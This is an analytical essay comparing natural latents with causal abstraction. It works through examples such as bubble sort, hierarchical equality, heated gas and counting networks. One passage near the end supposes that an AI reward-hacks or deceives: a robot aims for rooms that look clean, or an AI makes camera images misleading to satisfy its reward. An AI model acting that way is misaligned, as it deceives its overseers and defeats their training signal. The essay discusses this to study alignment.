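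A high-level causal model can describe a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its speed, height and mass. With the mass fixed, some speed and height can still produce any pair of energies, so the derived map between interventions translates "set the mass" as "do nothing". But changing the mass while the speed and height stay the same changes both energies, so the two models disagree. The energies are still a τ-abstraction if the modeller allows only interventions that set speed, height and mass together.

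Another example uses the number of black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 grid as its two variables. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so their counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Fixing one count can therefore restrict the other, but an intervention on a single variable must leave the other free to take any value.

In both the energy and pixel models, two high-level variables depend on the same low-level ones. A constructive abstraction doesn't allow this. It is a strong τ-abstraction in which each high-level variable is computed from its own separate group of low-level variables, though the high-level model may ignore some low-level variables entirely. Beckers and Halpern expected this kind to be the most common in practice, and conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive. They kept the weaker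 definitions because the energy and pixel models are useful too. Lorenz and Tull have since used category theory to express several of these notions in a common language.

### Three operations that simplify a model

Geiger and colleagues describe a constructive abstraction by its alignment. An alignment assigns a group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and specifies how the group's values translate into the high-level variable's values. They show that any alignment is equivalent to three operations in sequence:

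- Marginalisation removes the variables that the simple model ignores and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- Variable merge combines each group of variables into one variable, whose value lists all the old values.
- Value merge treats some of those values as the same.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red shows why value merge matters. Calling a crimson target the cause of the bird's peck is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. A model that merges the shades into "red" and "not red" identifies the cause at the right level of detail.

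Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the operations on a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂. Its three hidden units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to X₁ − X₂, X₂ − X₁ and X₁ + X₂.

| Step | Hidden variables | Output | With inputs 7 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) | 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7 |
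| Marginalise Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂) | 3 and 0, so the output is 7 |
| Merge Y₁ and Y₂ | the pair Y = (Y₁, Y₂) | the same formula | (3, 0), so the output is 7 |
| Merge the values of Y | G, which is 1 if Y₁ > 0 and 0 otherwise | X₁ if G = 1, X₂ if G = 0 | 1, so the output is 7 |

(Geiger and colleagues print the last test as Y₁ ≥ 0, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so that test would always succeed.)

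The final model determines which number is larger and outputs it. It gives the right answer for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails to match the network when someone intervenes on the hidden units. If the inputs stay at 7 and 4 while (Y₁, Y₂) is held at (0, 3), its value when the inputs are 4 and 7, the simple model has G = 0 and outputs 4. The network still outputs ½(0 + 3 + 7 + 4) = 7, because it uses the sum of Y₁ and Y₂, which is the same whichever of them is positive.

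A different value merge avoids the problem by keeping the sum Y₁ + Y₂, which is the gap between the inputs, instead of recording which unit is positive. The output is then half the total of the gap and the two inputs. This model agrees with the network however an experimenter sets the inputs, the pair of units, or both. The network adds half the distance between the two numbers to their midpoint, rather than determining which number is larger and then selecting it.

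So the three operations produce only a candidate, and someone still has to check whether the equation holds. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that candidates can fail and give a simpler example, in which merging the two values of a cause leaves its effect without a definite mechanism. They leave the general conditions for success to future work.

The operations can also turn a process into its end state. Bubble sort sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. A detailed causal model of it has a variable for each position after each pass, and variables for the comparisons. Geiger and colleagues marginalise the comparisons, merge all the passes for each position into one variable that holds its whole history, and then merge all histories that end in the same value. The resulting model has causal loops, in which the positions constrain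 one another and any sorted list is a solution.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons. But neurons in trained networks often respond to several concepts, and a single concept affects many of them. Geiger and colleagues handle this by first describing the network in different coordinates.

Their example is a network that outputs 1 only if both of its binary inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

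Y₁ = X₁ cos 20° + X₂ sin 20°

Y₂ = −X₁ sin 20° + X₂ cos 20°

The output unit reverses the rotation, adds the two results and tests whether the sum is 2. Both hidden units depend on both inputs, so neither corresponds to X₁ alone.

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the hidden units are 1.28 and 0.60. An experimenter wants to change the stored value of X₁ to 0 and leave X₂ alone. She has to set both hidden units to the values they take when the inputs are 0 and 1, which are 0.34 and 0.94. If she sets only Y₁, the hidden units are 0.34 and 0.60, and reversing the rotation gives 0.12 and 0.68, which doesn't match any pair of binary inputs.

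A bijective translation is a state map that pairs each state of the old model with exactly one state of the new one, so it loses no information. Here it rotates the hidden units back by 20 degrees, so that the first variable is X₁ and the second is X₂, and the experimenter can set either on its own. Geiger and colleagues prove that every bijective translation is an exact transformation. To find a high-level variable in a network, a researcher can therefore re-describe the activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and then look for a constructive abstraction in the new coordinates.

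Setting X₁ in the new coordinates must preserve the part of each neuron's value that comes from X₂. An ordinary intervention on the neurons would lose that part, because it replaces a neuron's mechanism with a constant and discards whatever the neuron would have computed. Setting X₁ therefore requires what Geiger and colleagues call an interventional, a rule that builds the new mechanisms from the old ones.

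Interventionals can change a model in any way, so Geiger and colleagues require them to behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. When two of them act on different variables, the order must not matter, and when two act on the same variable, the second must erase the effect of the first. Setting the digits of a number meets both requirements. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 2 gives 392 in either order, and a second change to the tens digit overwrites the first. Digits can therefore serve as variables even if the original model represents the number only as a whole. Replacing a value with its opposite fails the second requirement, because doing it twice restores the original value.

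### The hierarchical equality task

Hierarchical equality is a task from psychology that involves judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, and it has become a standard example in causal abstraction. The circuit with variables B₁, B₂ and C is a tree-shaped algorithm for this task, with one branch for each pair.

In Geiger and colleagues' version, each of the four objects is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, so there are 81 possible inputs. They set a network's weights by hand so that it carries out the tree-shaped algorithm. Two input neurons represent each object, with an arbitrary pair of numbers for each shape. In the alignment, B₁ corresponds to the first four neurons of the first hidden layer, B₂ to the other four, and C to the two output neurons. The remaining neurons don't correspond to any variable in the algorithm.

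The alignment also has to specify which activations correspond to B₁ = 1. Geiger and colleagues run the network and the algorithm on the same input and map the four neurons' activations to the value of B₁ in the algorithm. Activations that no input produces are not mapped to any value, so the test excludes interventions that would create them. If two inputs produce the same activations in the four neurons but different values of B₁, the procedure fails, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

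For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". If we hold the four neurons for B₁ at the activations they have when the first pair is a square and a triangle, this corresponds to setting B₁ to 0 in the algorithm. B₂ is also 0, so C becomes 1, and the network's answer also changes to "true". Code from Geiger and colleagues confirms the equation for all the interventions that the alignment covers. For interventions that fix both B₁ and B₂, the code checks every combination of one input for the network to process and two to supply the activations, which makes 81³ = 531,441 combinations.

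### Approximate abstraction

The hand-built network passes because its makers designed it to. A trained network will rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and exact transformation has no way to distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. An approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no test with a score, for which the researcher has to choose:

- a distance between states of the simple model, which measures how far the two sides of the equation differ after an intervention;
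- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts;
- a statistic, such as the average or the maximum, which combines the distances into one number.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a detailed model that adds two whole numbers and a simple model that adds only their last digits. The state map keeps the last digit of each number and of their sum. (They describe the simple model as adding multiples of 10, but their maps and calculation use last digits.) For 12 + 25, the detailed model gives 37, which maps to 7, and the simple model also gives 2 + 5 = 7. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which maps to 2, but the simple model gives 7 + 5 = 12.

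The error is 10 when adding the last digits produces a carry, and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and the worst case is 10.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of interventions. The simple model makes no errors if the experimenter tries only numbers that end in 0 to 4, but every error is 10 if she tries only numbers that end in 5 to 9. An average is informative only if the distribution of interventions reflects the cases that matter. The maximum error, which Beckers and his colleagues used in an earlier definition, doesn't depend on how likely each intervention is, but one rare failure can determine the score.

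The choice of distance also matters. If the researcher records only whether the two answers agree, the simple model is right 55% of the time, and a miss by 1 would count as much as a miss by 10. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for neural networks, is a special case of this agreement measure. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

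### Errors in a chain of abstractions

People often stack abstractions. A computer's hardware manipulates bits, assembly code describes the hardware, and a program in an ordinary language describes the assembly code. If both steps are exact transformations, so is their composition. Beckers and Halpern prove the same for uniform transformations.

With approximate steps, the errors can build up. Suppose that a middle model approximates the detailed one with a worst-case error of e₁, and that the top model approximates the middle one with a worst-case error of e₂. By the triangle inequality, the error of the whole chain is at most

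K·e₁ + e₂

where K is the largest factor by which the second state map can stretch the distance between two states. If the second map never increases distances, the errors simply add. The same bound holds for average errors, provided that e₂ is an average over the interventions that the first step passes on.

K can be very large. Suppose a detailed simulation heats water to 99.9 °C, and the middle model predicts 100.1 °C. The error is 0.2 degrees, but a top model that records only whether the water has reached 100 °C gives the wrong answer. Any map that sorts a continuous quantity into categories carries this risk, and value merges in neural networks often do this.

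Probabilistic models can avoid the problem if the distance compares distributions. Total variation, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Applying the same map to both distributions cannot increase it, so K is at most 1, and two steps with errors of 0.05 have a combined error of at most 0.1. Lorenz and Tull cite Rischel and Weichwald (2021), who study how such bounds behave when abstractions are composed.

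### Learning an abstraction from data

The discussion so far has assumed that both models and the maps between them are given. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for learning the state map from data. Earlier work needed every mechanism in both models, but this method needs only the two causal graphs, the intervention map, and samples from each model without intervention and after each intervention.

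Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For each intervention, the method looks for a plan that moves the detailed model's samples onto the simple model's. An abstraction requires a single τ that works for all interventions, so Felekis and colleagues add constraints that link the plans. These constraints keep the plans consistent with the rules of causal inference, which determine how the distribution after an intervention follows from the distribution without it. The method then averages the plans into one map, which assigns each detailed state a probability distribution over the simple model's states.

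The other ingredient is the cost of moving probability between two states. The states belong to different models, so there is no natural distance between them. Felekis and colleagues lower this cost for every intervention that is consistent with the detailed model's state and whose translation is consistent with the simple model's state.

The method was tested by leaving out one intervention at a time and measuring how well the learned map predicted its effects. In a simulated example, the detailed model has smoking cause tar deposits, which cause cancer, and the simple model leaves out the tar. The average error was 0.010 ± 0.005 on a measure related to KL divergence. Averaging plans learned separately, with the same cost function but without the causal constraints, gave an error of 0.013 ± 0.002, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the constraints help. The cost function made a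 much larger difference, as the method's error rose to 0.087 with a generic cost that ignores interventions.

The advantage disappears when there are few interventions. In a version of the smoking example with only two interventions, the generic cost did slightly better. It also did better on real data from battery manufacturing, with an error of 0.220 against 0.379. In that data, one laboratory had measured a battery coating at several locations and another had recorded a single value. Felekis and colleagues used the learned map to pool the two datasets, and predictions from the pooled data were more accurate than those from the earlier method that required complete models.

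Saulus and colleagues learn the high-level model itself, using only measurements of the detailed system. They assume that the low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor is a function of some low-level variables and influences others. They obtain the detailed model by leaving out the factors, and the high-level model, which describes how the factors affect one another, by leaving out the low-level variables. They prove that the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the detailed one.

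Fixing a low-level variable can change a factor's mechanism without fixing the factor's value. Suppose that factor Z₃ depends on the variables X₄ and X₆, which depend on the factors Z₁ and Z₂ respectively. Fixing X₄ changes the mechanism of Z₃ so that it no longer responds to Z₁ but still responds to Z₂. The translated intervention is therefore an interventional. A low-level variable can also contribute to several factors, so the result need not be a constructive abstraction.

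Because the factors are unobserved, different sets of factors might fit the same data. Saulus and colleagues narrow the possibilities with an anchor assumption that each factor has at least one variable that influences only that factor, and at least one variable that only that factor influences. They argue this is reasonable for large systems, since some genes identify a single type of cell and some neurons may serve a single concept. Given the detailed causal graph, the assumption determines how the factors connect to the variables, up to the order of the factors. Each factor's values are determined only up to an invertible relabelling, or up to scale and zero point if the factors are linear functions of the variables.

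Their learning method searches for factors that predict the low-level data well, subject to the anchor assumption and a preference for few connections. They also prove that if there is a limit to how much the learned mechanisms can magnify differences in their inputs, the average abstraction error is at most a linear function of the training objective. Improving the fit to the data therefore also tightens this bound. The bound applies to the average over a given set of interventions, so the error could still be large for a few of them.

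Saulus and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true factors. The correlation between learned and true factors averaged 0.83 over 13 set-ups in which at least some mechanisms were linear. It fell to 0.63 when all the mechanisms were nonlinear, as one would expect if the method recovers factors only up to an arbitrary relabelling. A measure that allows for nonlinear relabelling gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. Results varied considerably between simulated systems. For each system, the researchers trained 60 models and kept the one that best fitted held-out data.

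They also applied the method to small networks trained to recognise numbers divisible by 6. Nobody knows the true factors in these networks, so they compared the method's results with concepts a person would use, such as divisibility by 2, divisibility by 3 and the sum of the digits. Divisibility by 5, 7 and 11, which is irrelevant to the task, served as a control.

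## The same systems described by both theories

This section compares natural latents with causal abstraction directly, by applying both sets of definitions to the same systems. The derivations in the three comparisons are original except where the text names a source.

### A green line in two pictures

Wentworth and Lorell describe an art project in which Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy without the purple ones. Bob then adds purple lines of his own. An observer who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's needs to remember only the green lines.

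A single-bit version is easier to analyse. Suppose a green line can appear in only one place and does so half the time. The two pictures are the observables X₁ and X₂, and the purple lines are private noise. Whether the green line is present is an exact natural latent because either picture reveals it and the two pictures are independent given its value.

An exact natural latent labels the blocks of the joint distribution. A discussion under one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts suggests finding these blocks by linking every pair of values of X₁ and X₂ that can occur together. Each connected group is a block. For the pictures, this produces two groups, one with the green line and one without.

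Several processes could produce these pictures. Alice might decide whether to draw the line and Bob copy her, or the other way around. They might also both trace a stencil that has the line half the time. The joint distribution of the pictures is the same in every case, so the natural latent is the same too.

Now suppose an experimenter makes Alice draw the green line, regardless of her plans. If Bob copies Alice, his picture always has the line too. If Alice copies Bob, or if they both trace the stencil, his picture still has it only half the time. A high-level causal model that ignores the purple lines needs an arrow from Alice's line to Bob's if he copies her, the opposite arrow if she copies him, and arrows from the stencil to both pictures if they trace it. Each model is exact for one process and makes wrong predictions about the others, so one natural latent corresponds to three different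 causal abstractions. The lamps had the same ambiguity but no exact natural latent. This example shows that the ambiguity can occur even when the latent is exact.

A simpler causal model could contain only the natural latent, as a single variable G. The state map gives G a value when the pictures agree and leaves it undefined when they don't. Geiger and colleagues allow such partial maps, but they count the equation for an exact transformation as false if an intervention produces a state that the map doesn't cover. Making Alice draw the line translates to "set G to 1", and the equation holds for this intervention if Bob copies her. If they both trace a stencil that has no line, Bob's picture still has no line after the intervention, so the pictures disagree and the equation fails.

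Changing both pictures together sets G in all three cases. If the modeller allowed no other intervention, the model with G alone would be an exact transformation of each of the three detailed models. Causal abstraction distinguishes the three models only when the modeller also allows interventions on one picture at a time.

A defender of natural latents can reply that two people may share the concept of the green line, and talk about it without confusion, even if they disagree about who copied whom. But a defender of causal abstraction can point out that they can't tell from the concept which artist to persuade if they want the line to disappear from both pictures.

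### Whether two shapes match

In the hierarchical equality task, the variable B₁ records whether the first two objects match. It is an exact high-level variable of the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. But if the four inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be a triangle, a square or a pentagon, B₁ fails both conditions for a natural latent over the inputs.

The first pair match with probability 1/3, so B₁ has 0.918 bits of entropy. Learning that the first object is a triangle leaves the probability of a match at 1/3 and the uncertainty at 0.918 bits. A single input therefore gives no information about B₁, although the first two together determine it. The weaker form of redundancy, which leaves out one input at a time, fails too, because without the first object, the other inputs still leave 0.918 bits of uncertainty.

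B₁ also fails mediation. The inputs start out independent, but for someone who knows that the first pair match, either object reveals the other. If the pair don't match, seeing the second object rules out one shape for the first and leaves two, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The mediation error is therefore

I(X₁; X₂ | B₁) = log₂ 3 − (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1) = 0.918 bits

No other variable does better, because the only exact natural latent over independent inputs is a constant.

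A latent over two independent observables can carry very little information, even when small errors are allowed. If its redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the bound for approximate latents limits its entropy to at most ε₁ + ε₂ bits. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with no content the "empty latent", and expect to find it between distant parts of a magnet whose neighbouring atoms only weakly influence one another.

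This is a serious limitation because facts that depend on several parts at once are common. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay gave the example of a dog described atom by atom, in which no single atom shows whether the animal is a dog or a cat. The commenter's harder case was a precisely engineered nanomachine, where even a sizeable part needn't reveal what the machine is doing. Its twelfth appendage, for example, might be in the same exact position whether the machine is extracting resources or travelling fast.

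The reply, from someone working on the theory, accepted that requiring every part to reveal the latent is wrong for most everyday abstractions. Requiring only that the latent be recoverable with any one part missing is too weak, since a dog is recognisable with far more than one atom missing. The reply suggested a condition based on random subsets, such as 2% of the atoms, but noted that a simple version fails because information can be spread so that any 2% of the parts reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing. Spreading it this way requires parts with enormous entropy, so limiting their size might make the condition work. Even then, the condition might admit "dog" but would not admit B₁, which always needs the same two inputs.

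A better defense of natural latents is to choose different observables. In the small network, the first two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). One observable can be the first pair of objects, and the other can be these two units. Since the objects determine the units, the natural latent is the units' joint value. If the shapes are coded as 0, 1 and 3, this value distinguishes every ordered pair of different shapes and has 2.64 bits of entropy, compared with 0.918 bits for B₁.

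This latent is more detailed than B₁ because it distinguishes a triangle followed by a square from a square followed by a triangle. Merging these values requires also knowing that the network's answer doesn't depend on the distinction. B₁ itself is a natural latent if the second observable is the list of the network's answers when the first pair is combined with every possible second pair, but compiling this list amounts to running experiments.

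Causal abstraction can test B₁ without any special choice of observables, but someone has to propose B₁ first. Its advantage is clearest for D₁ in the rival circuit. D₁ has the same joint distribution with the inputs and the output as B₁, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

### Heating part of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell assume that a gas is near equilibrium when they discuss its separate regions. Any large enough region then reveals the temperature of the others. A heater in one corner can make their temperatures differ.

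Suppose that a gas is equally likely to start at 20 °C or 30 °C, and let the observables be the left and right halves of its container. A heater in the left half is equally likely to stay off or to warm that half by 10 °C. Just afterwards, if the left half is at 30 °C, the right half could be at 20 °C or 30 °C. Knowing the left half's temperature now leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the right half's, compared with none before the heating.

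There is now no exact natural latent. A left half at 30 °C can occur with either temperature on the right, so the linking procedure puts all the values in one group. The only redundant variable is therefore a constant, which fails mediation because the halves still share 0.5 bits of information.

This result depends on the uncertainty about the heater. If the heater always adds exactly 10 degrees, the starting temperature is still a natural latent, even though the gas no longer has a single current temperature. An observer can read the starting temperature from the right half, or subtract 10 from the temperature of the left half.

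Whether temperature is well defined after an intervention depends on where the heat goes and how long the experimenter waits:

| Intervention | Do the regions agree afterwards? | Effect on temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Surround the gas with a large bath at 40 °C and wait | Yes | Sets it to 40 °C |
| Add a fixed amount of heat in one place and wait | Yes | Raises it by a fixed amount |
| Compress the gas slowly with a piston | Yes, throughout | Changes it together with pressure and density |
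| Heat one half and measure at once | No | The gas has no single temperature |
| Divide the gas with an insulating wall that can slide, then heat one side | Not on temperature, but they agree on pressure | Each side has its own |

Geiger and colleagues require that a second intervention on a variable erase the first, and only the bath meets this requirement. A bath at 40 °C followed by one at 25 °C leaves the gas at 25 °C, but two doses of heat from the heater that each raise the temperature by 10 degrees raise it by 20 in total. The heater therefore acts on a different variable, the amount of heat supplied, which affects the temperature.

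Local heating also poses a problem for causal abstraction. A modeller might define temperature as the average of the two halves, which always has a value. Suppose the gas starts at 20 °C and the left half contains a piece of wax that melts at 35 °C. Heating either half to 40 °C raises the average to 30 °C, but only heating the left half melts the wax, at least at first. Setting the average temperature to a given value therefore has no single effect, which is also the problem with total cholesterol.

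However, if the halves are equal and the container is insulated, both gases settle at 30 °C. The average is then a good causal variable for effects that depend only on the final temperature. For effects that occur before the gases settle, the modeller can use two temperatures or forbid local heating, as Beckers and Halpern forbid changing only the mass in their model of a falling object's energy.

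Another commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay used a gear to distinguish prediction from control. The position of one tooth is enough to work out where the rest of the gear is, and pushing that tooth turns the whole gear. The commenter considered these properties related but distinct, and thought a definition of abstraction should start with what information allows an agent to do. The two properties separate in a gas at equilibrium, where measuring one region reveals the temperature everywhere, but heating one region doesn't immediately heat the others.

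Natural latents are defined for a particular distribution, and a heater changes the distribution, which answers the charge of inconsistency. Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change in which variables are natural latents. In their model of a magnet, distant parts share no information when neighbouring atoms interact weakly, but share an overall direction when the interaction is strong. However, an agent who learned about temperature by watching undisturbed gases would still have no warning that the concept fails near a heater.

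### What each theory requires and provides

| | Natural latents | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | A joint distribution over the observables, and a division into parts | A low-level model, a proposed high-level model, maps between their states and interventions, and a set of allowed interventions |
| Output | A latent that is unique up to relabelling, or the finding that none exists | A verdict on the proposed model, or a score |
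| Information needed | The probabilities of the observables | The results of interventions in both models |
| Unit of error | Bits | A distance chosen by the researcher, such as degrees or the share of wrong answers |
| Guarantee | It is a function of the latent of any agent who makes the same predictions about the same parts and whose latent mediates between them | The high-level model correctly predicts the translated result of every allowed intervention |

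The main difference is that a researcher derives a natural latent from a distribution and a choice of parts, while standard causal abstraction tests a high-level model that someone has supplied. Even when Geiger et al. build a high-level model from an alignment, the alignment already specifies the variables and their values. The learning methods of Felekis et al. and Saulus et al. require the researcher to supply less, but they depend on further assumptions, such as a known causal graph or anchor variables.

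This advantage of natural latents is limited because the linking procedure works only in the exact case. If Bob miscopies the green line once in a million pictures, every combination becomes possible and the procedure returns a constant, although the green line is still an excellent approximate latent.

Finding natural latents also requires dividing the system into parts. In the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's post, one contributor suggested that the world's causal structure supplies these parts, as small regions of space and time. An agent's sensors and actuators occupy particular places, which forces some such division on it. If this is right, natural latents also depend on causal structure, but only for the choice of parts.

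Two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information, whereas many high-level models can pass causal abstraction's test for the same network. If an algorithm is an exact transformation of a network, any exact transformation of the algorithm also passes the test for that network. This helps someone who wants explanations at several levels of detail, but it means that passing the test doesn't identify one correct set of concepts.

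There is also no general way to convert errors from one theory to the other. Suppose Bob's green line differs from Alice's in 1% of pictures. If we take Alice's line as the latent, its mediation and redundancy errors add up to 0.081 bits, whatever process produced the pictures. We can also build a causal model in which Alice's line determines Bob's. We score it by how often it correctly predicts his line after an experimenter sets hers. The model scores 99% if Bob copies Alice, but only 50%, no better than chance, if they both trace a stencil.

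Some abstractions therefore fit one theory but not the other. B₁ has a precise causal role but is not a natural latent over the inputs. Causal abstraction is harder to apply to variables that no ordinary experiment can set, such as Wentworth and Lorell's example of the general properties of dogs. One dog may have three legs, but any thousand dogs chosen at random will show that most have four, so these properties are approximately a natural latent between two large random groups of dogs. If the modeller allows no relevant interventions, the equation for exact transformations is easy to satisfy and gives little reason to prefer "dog" to an arbitrary grouping of animals.

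A defender of causal abstraction can reply that dogs resemble one another because of common ancestry, and that breeders intervene on what later dogs inherit. A detailed enough causal model would include ancestry and inheritance as variables, and "dog" might be a good summary of them. A defender of natural latents can reply that a concept of matching shapes is worth having only if something else depends on whether the shapes match, and that this other thing should be included among the observables.

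## How each theory explains concepts that different minds share

Two minds can share a concept in at least three senses. Translation means someone who knows the state of one mind's concept could work out the state of the other's. Convergence means the minds separately learn the same concept. Shared use means the concept plays the same role in what each mind does next.

A counting task shows how these can differ. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small neural networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens of various kinds and then, after a trigger, produce the same number of response tokens. Some were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single state that they update at each step. Others were transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which can access all the earlier tokens at every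 step.

The GRUs keep a tally in their running state. The transformers recount at each step, according to earlier work that Grant cites. Both compute the same number, so translating between them is easy. But changing a GRU's tally changes how many responses it gives, while changing the number at one step of a transformer doesn't have the same effect, because the transformer recounts at the next step.

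### What the translation theorem guarantees for a person and an AI

In the counting task, the number of tokens is an exact natural latent between the demonstration and the response. Either one reveals the number, and once the number is known, the kinds of tokens in the demonstration give no further information about the response. In a GRU, the demonstration can affect the response only through the running state, so the state at the trigger mediates between the two. The theorem therefore guarantees that this state determines the number, whatever the GRU's weights. In a transformer, information can take many routes from the demonstration to the response, and only the earlier activations taken together are sure to mediate, so the theorem doesn't imply that any one of them contains the number.

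The same guarantee applies to a person and an AI system that make the same predictions about two parts of the world. If the person's concept is a natural latent between those parts, any internal variable of the AI that mediates between them must determine that concept.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how an interpretability researcher could use this on the neural network that predicts die rolls. The observables are the first 100 numbers and the next 100. If she finds activations that mediate between the two batches, they must encode the die's bias, and may encode other information too. If she finds activations that she can estimate precisely from either batch alone, the bias must determine them, but they might capture only part of it, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations that pass both tests contain the same information as the bias. She can learn all this without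 understanding the rest of the network.

The theorem guarantees only that a function exists, so raw data can satisfy it too. The colour of a photographed bicycle can be computed from the data on a camera's memory card, but nobody would say the card has a concept of colour. Likewise, an AI that keeps a full record of its observations need not have computed the person's concept or stored it separately from everything else.

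According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably combine several latents that satisfy different conditions. The essay mentions unfinished work on a simple model of clustering that has two sets of latents, each natural over different variables once the other set is known. Until someone extends the theorem to such structures, it covers the component latents of most everyday concepts but not the concepts as a whole.

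### From translatable to learned

Wentworth and Lorell also argue informally that learners will tend to acquire natural latents, though they say this question wasn't their main focus. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel benefits from sending only the natural latent. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must reach the same conclusions when any single input is lost benefits from tracking it.

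To test the argument, suppose the two pictures can contain two green lines, A and B, each present half the time and independent of the other. Each line, when present, appears in both pictures, and each picture also has purple lines of its own. A learner sees the first picture, stores a few bits, and uses them to predict the second. The natural latent consists of two bits, one for whether each green line is present.

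With two bits of memory, a learner that predicts as well as possible must store, in some code, whether each green line is present, so any two such learners converge on the same information. With one bit, it could store whether A is present, whether B is present, or whether exactly one of them is. Each choice removes one bit of uncertainty about the second picture, so prediction alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. If two learners see the same pictures, and one stores whether A is present while the other stores whether exactly one line is present, they predict equally well, but neither bit gives any information about the other. The translation theorem doesn't apply because neither bit is a mediator.

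With three bits, a learner can store both green lines and a purple one from the first picture. Limited bandwidth then no longer leads it to the natural latent unless storing the extra bit is penalised. Robustness does help here, because a learner that must reach the same state from either picture can't store a purple line that appears in only one. It can't help a learner with one bit, because A, B and the comparison can each be read equally well from either picture.

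So the argument depends on assumptions about memory, computation and the need for robustness that the theorem doesn't make. The counting networks give the argument limited support. The GRUs carry the count forward because they have to pass the demonstration through one state, while the transformers don't have this bottleneck and recompute the count. But a GRU's state in these experiments has 128 dimensions, and Grant could transfer the behaviour between networks using as few as four of them, so limited space in the state is unlikely to be the whole reason the GRUs keep a count.

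People also have concepts that the argument doesn't predict, such as whether two shapes match, which is not a natural latent between independent shapes.

### Objections to natural latents as shared concepts

One objection is that natural latents depend on who chooses the parts of the world. Grant also trained GRUs on a version of the counting task where the number of responses is the remainder when the count is divided by 4. The demonstration is the same, but the response now reveals only the remainder, so the natural latent shrinks from the count (4.3 bits) to the remainder (2 bits). Two minds that look at the same thing can therefore have different natural latents if they need to predict different things from it. For example, a person who cooks and an AI that reads recipes might divide up a kitchen quite differently.

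Wentworth and Lorell reply that agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist, and use words for those latents. How the agents divide the world into parts matters less for something that leaves traces in many places. Almost any two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so people who divide the gas differently will still find that temperature. The reply is less convincing for things that leave few traces, such as another person's intentions.

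A more serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to pursue human goals is that natural latents are fixed only up to relabelling. If two thorough inspectors each record whether a room is clean and whether it looks clean, the natural latent between their reports is the pair of answers. But the pair "is it clean?" and "is its appearance misleading?" contains exactly the same information, and the theory doesn't favour either description. The theorem guarantees that an AI can represent the pair, but it doesn't identify which component a cleaning robot should aim for, and a person who trains the robot by approving photographs will reward rooms that look clean. The same problem applies to "good" and "seems good", where picking the wrong one could do much more harm.

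A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised a related worry about deception and wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The translation guarantee covers only latents that account for the dependence between the chosen observables. If those observables are camera images, an AI that makes the images misleading can satisfy every condition.

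The best reply is to choose observables that separate the two concepts. For example, swabs from different corners of the room show whether it is clean but not how it looks, so the natural latent between them is cleanliness alone. Suitable measurements should be easy to find for some concepts, such as "diamond", but for "good" it's hard to think of any that a capable deceiver couldn't influence. Training might still favour the right component if the network represents it more strongly, because the update to a weight is proportional to the activity of the neuron that feeds it. But that would depend on the network's history, and the theorem makes no assumptions about that history.

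The third objection is that if present AI systems converge on human concepts, the reason may be their shared data rather than any structure that every intelligent observer would discover. These systems learn from photographs, text and code, which people made at human scales with human instruments. Even the concept of temperature depends on how someone observes a gas. Over a billionth of a second, neighbouring regions share much more than their temperature, such as a passing sound wave.

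This undermines the stronger claim that natural latents are the same for all observers, but translation between people and AI systems can still work. Another commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people can't, and the reply was that the agents need to agree only about some parts of the world.

Suppose a gas contains two isotopes of argon in an unknown ratio. An AI with an instrument that weighs atoms can measure the ratio in any region, so its natural latent includes both the ratio and the temperature. The natural latent of a person with a thermometer includes only the temperature. If a latent makes the AI's detailed readings of two regions independent, it also makes the coarser thermometer readings independent, so it is a mediator for those too and determines the person's concept. The person's concept doesn't determine the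 AI's, because thermometer data can't reveal the ratio. People could therefore find their own concepts in an AI that also makes decisions using concepts they have no words for.

### Testing whether two networks use a concept in the same way

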